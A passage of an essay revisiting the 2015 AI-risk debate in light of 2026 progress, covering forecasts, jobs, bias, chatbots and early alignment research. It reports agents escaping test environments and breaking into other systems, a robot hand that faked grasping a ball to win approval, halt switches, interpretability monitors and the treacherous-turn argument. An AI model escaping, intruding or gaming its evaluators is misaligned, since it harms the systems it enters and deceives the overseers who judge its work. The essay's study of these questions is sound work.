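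Etzioni answered in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

A larger survey that year, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, asked researchers about safety work. Nearly half wanted more of it, and 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. More than half also guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about AI timelines, although predictions varied enormously. People who wrote in 2015 that "experts think" superintelligence is near, or far, were probably generalising from their colleagues' views.

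### How the dates have held up

| Who, and when | What they were dating | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015 | AI that might "turn evil" | Hundreds or perhaps thousands of years |
| Atkinson, 2015 | Fully autonomous AI | "a long, long way off", nearer a century than a decade |
| ITIF's panel, 2015 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 150 years |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Probably not within two decades |
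| Most-cited researchers, 2013 | AI able to do most professions | Even odds by 2050 |
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | Mostly more than 25 years, or never |

None of these forecasts has failed yet. No machine can do most human professions in late 2026, since many of them involve physical work, and the fellows' 25 years don't end for another 15. But some of the reasons behind the longer forecasts no longer hold. According to FedScoop, Manuela Veloso doubted at ITIF's debate that "the integration of all the capabilities", such as language and planning, was in prospect. A single model can now write prose, plan a project, program it and test the result. Ng thought computers might be creative some day, but told Splinter that this too "might be hundreds of years from now".

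In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng clearly saw that a scarcity of labelled data was holding AI back. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning came from systems that learn from examples people have labelled. He was excited about systems that could learn without labels, and hoped for a breakthrough, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". Large language models learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text, so the breakthrough came roughly in the area he had hoped it would. But if its timing was unpredictable, nobody could know that the danger from AI was centuries away.

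Experts began to predict earlier dates for advances in AI after ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, the researchers gave at least even odds that AI would reach several milestones by 2028. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

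Even these dates may prove too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the result. But most of his comparisons use published scores. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

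Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

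The evaluator METR measures the longest software tasks, by the time a skilled person would need, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. Most forecasters on a panel Todd had joined expected that length to be three hours at the end of 2026, but AI passed three hours in April. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, with engineers mostly directing and reviewing the work.

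AI is also doing part of the research that produces better AI, though how much this speeds up progress is less clear. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

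Several findings give reason for caution about that forecast. METR's own estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given only even odds of reaching the milestone before 2029. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in the spring of 2026 when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century. Forecasters like these have lately underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but the most aggressive forecasts could still be wrong.

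The exact date matters little to the 2015 dispute, because Russell had claimed only that the chance of building such AI was too large to neglect. That claim looks far more plausible in 2026 than "hundreds of years" does. The people who wanted safety work to start early had not foreseen the pace either. Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum gave later dates than AI scientists did. If he was right that the safety work would take decades, and Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the work began much too late.

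### Autonomy, and what remains open about extinction

In 2015 Etzioni also made an argument that didn't depend on dates. He said the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted him first among the researchers. He was right that a system can be clever without acting on its own. A chess program, for example, can find the best move without playing it.

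But companies found that customers would pay for systems that act, so they built agents. These agents pursue goals that people give them, so Etzioni's distinction still holds, but it is much less reassuring. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

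These incidents are good evidence that loss of control is a practical engineering problem. A company whose systems could not act for themselves would have no reason to build a 35-second switch. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the models were not superintelligent, people noticed the problems, and OpenAI was able to stop its own work for 11 days. A sceptic can fairly say the pause proves that companies find such faults and repair them. Someone who fears extinction can reply, repeating Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn, that a switch works only on a system that hasn't found a way round it. Counting incidents can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how the behaviour of today's agents carries over to a machine far more capable than its supervisors.

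Ng is still unworried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking them to get publicity and shape regulation. He saw the wave of attention as a campaign, but Constantin reports signs that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. Within days of Coxon's resignation, tech workers were parodying his post, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones.

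If 8 billion people are alive, Ng's figure implies 800 expected deaths over the century. The 5% that researchers gave in 2016 is 500,000 times larger than his figure. Such a gap would be astonishing in any field with data, but nobody has past cases from which to calculate either number. In 2015 Ng also said the danger was too far away for anyone to work on productively, and that argument can't justify the same confidence now that very capable AI is much closer. He would need another reason to think it will be safe. He may have one, since he always doubted that software would turn evil, but Russell's argument never depended on software turning evil.

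### Jobs, discrimination and chatbots

While at Baidu, Ng complained that fear of killer AI was causing leaders to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should have been dealing with job displacement. In March 2016 he expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years. Ten years later, economists still disagree about whether it has replaced many.

The most worrying figures for the United States come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios (*1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations traced the gap to reduced hiring, found little sign of layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause.

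That caution is sensible. The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company had a system that could do an office worker's job. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have had enough staff. A projected trend also depends on which years it is based on. But when a company never advertises a job, there is nobody to interview about why it disappeared, so AI's share of the gap would be hard to see even if it were large.

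Call centres should be an easier case, because chatbots clearly can answer customers. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Yet the industry association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. AI may be removing some of this work while companies move the rest to cheaper countries.

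Todd, who found that forecasters had underestimated AI almost everywhere else, agrees that it has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output. Some executives have moderated their forecasts. Dario Amodei had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but according to the computer scientist Cal Newport, Amodei now expects it to replace large parts of jobs and change what people do in them. Sam Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Executives have customers and legislators to reassure, so their revised forecasts are modest evidence.

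Arvind Narayanan, who gave up the distraction claim, expects a harm that is less dramatic than mass unemployment and would not show up in a count of jobs. *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his worry that people will keep their jobs but do "janitorial work", checking what machines produce and taking the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent.

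Crawford and Calo had better evidence than Ng, because they described discrimination that researchers had already measured. That discrimination has persisted in newer technology. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) adapted Sweeney's test to language models. They put names associated with black and white men and women on real résumés and had the models match the résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured the white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons. Because this was an experiment with three models, it doesn't measure how often employers reject people this way, but it shows that a decade of attention to biased software had not removed the problem.

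The older predictive systems that worried ProPublica in 2016 are also still in use, and they have changed less than the systems that worried Bostrom. Narayanan told Lichtenberg that his main criticism was of software sold to hospitals, insurers, employers and courts to predict what individuals will do. But he considers generative AI useful to nearly everyone who works with information.

Hardly anyone in the 2015 debate foresaw the harm to teenagers who confide in chatbots, which is the present harm that has since moved legislators fastest. Ng wrote instead about jobs, Geist about submarines, and Crawford and Calo about police and hospitals. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely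 to seek out a chatbot, and 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person. The evidence for the gravest harm, suicide, still consists mostly of individual cases, several of which are now in court.

It would have been hard to prepare for this in 2015 by working only on the harms visible then. Waiting for a harm to appear before studying it is a poor policy for present dangers too, which counts against the argument of those who told Russell to wait.

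### Whether early research paid off

Researchers who started early could still have wasted their time, like Alexander's imaginary Turing with a locked box of punch cards. The best evidence that they did not is a method developed in work on simple games and simulated robots.

Russell had proposed that machines should learn what people want by watching them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare instead. A person sees two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

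*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The system then practises by trial and error to get a high score from the reward model, so a person needs to judge only a tiny fraction of what it does. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to write down what a good backflip is, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

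OpenAI applied the same method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Companies still train their models on human preferences, though they have added much to the method.

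This refutes the strong version of the objection, that nobody could do useful work until human-level systems existed. The method carried over to a kind of AI that few people in 2015 had in mind. It is less clear that the work needed people who feared extinction. Other researchers had already studied learning from preferences, and companies would have wanted obedient products anyway. The method also made language models easier to sell, as the blogger henryaj complained.

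The 2017 experiments also gave an early sign of the main weakness of training on human feedback. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the person watching approved. This is a form of the King Midas problem, since the system was trained to win approval and did so without doing what people wanted.

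Chris Olah's research has taken longer. In 2015 he and colleagues at Google published strange pictures made by running an image-recognition network in reverse. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, made the technique more systematic. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make one part of the network respond as strongly as possible, which showed what that part had learned to detect. They wanted to understand how networks work internally, so that people would not have to judge them by behaviour alone.

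Hope of fully explaining how a model works has faded. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that this had proven difficult and that the team would concentrate on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were doing better. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

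Two successes are a biased sample, because people remember the research that worked. MIRI spent those years on the mathematics of ideal reasoners. *Logical Induction* (2016), for example, presented a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. This work was respectable mathematics, but it has had little visible effect on how companies train AI. In January 2024 MIRI, which had argued longest for an early start, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought research very unlikely to succeed in time.

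Another problem with current methods is that good behaviour learned in one situation may not carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways, then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test.

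So some alignment training carries over, and researchers are beginning to learn which kinds. But seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Alexander distrusted early tests because of the treacherous turn, but a model that has only learned to handle the cases it was trained on would pass the same tests without planning to deceive anyone.
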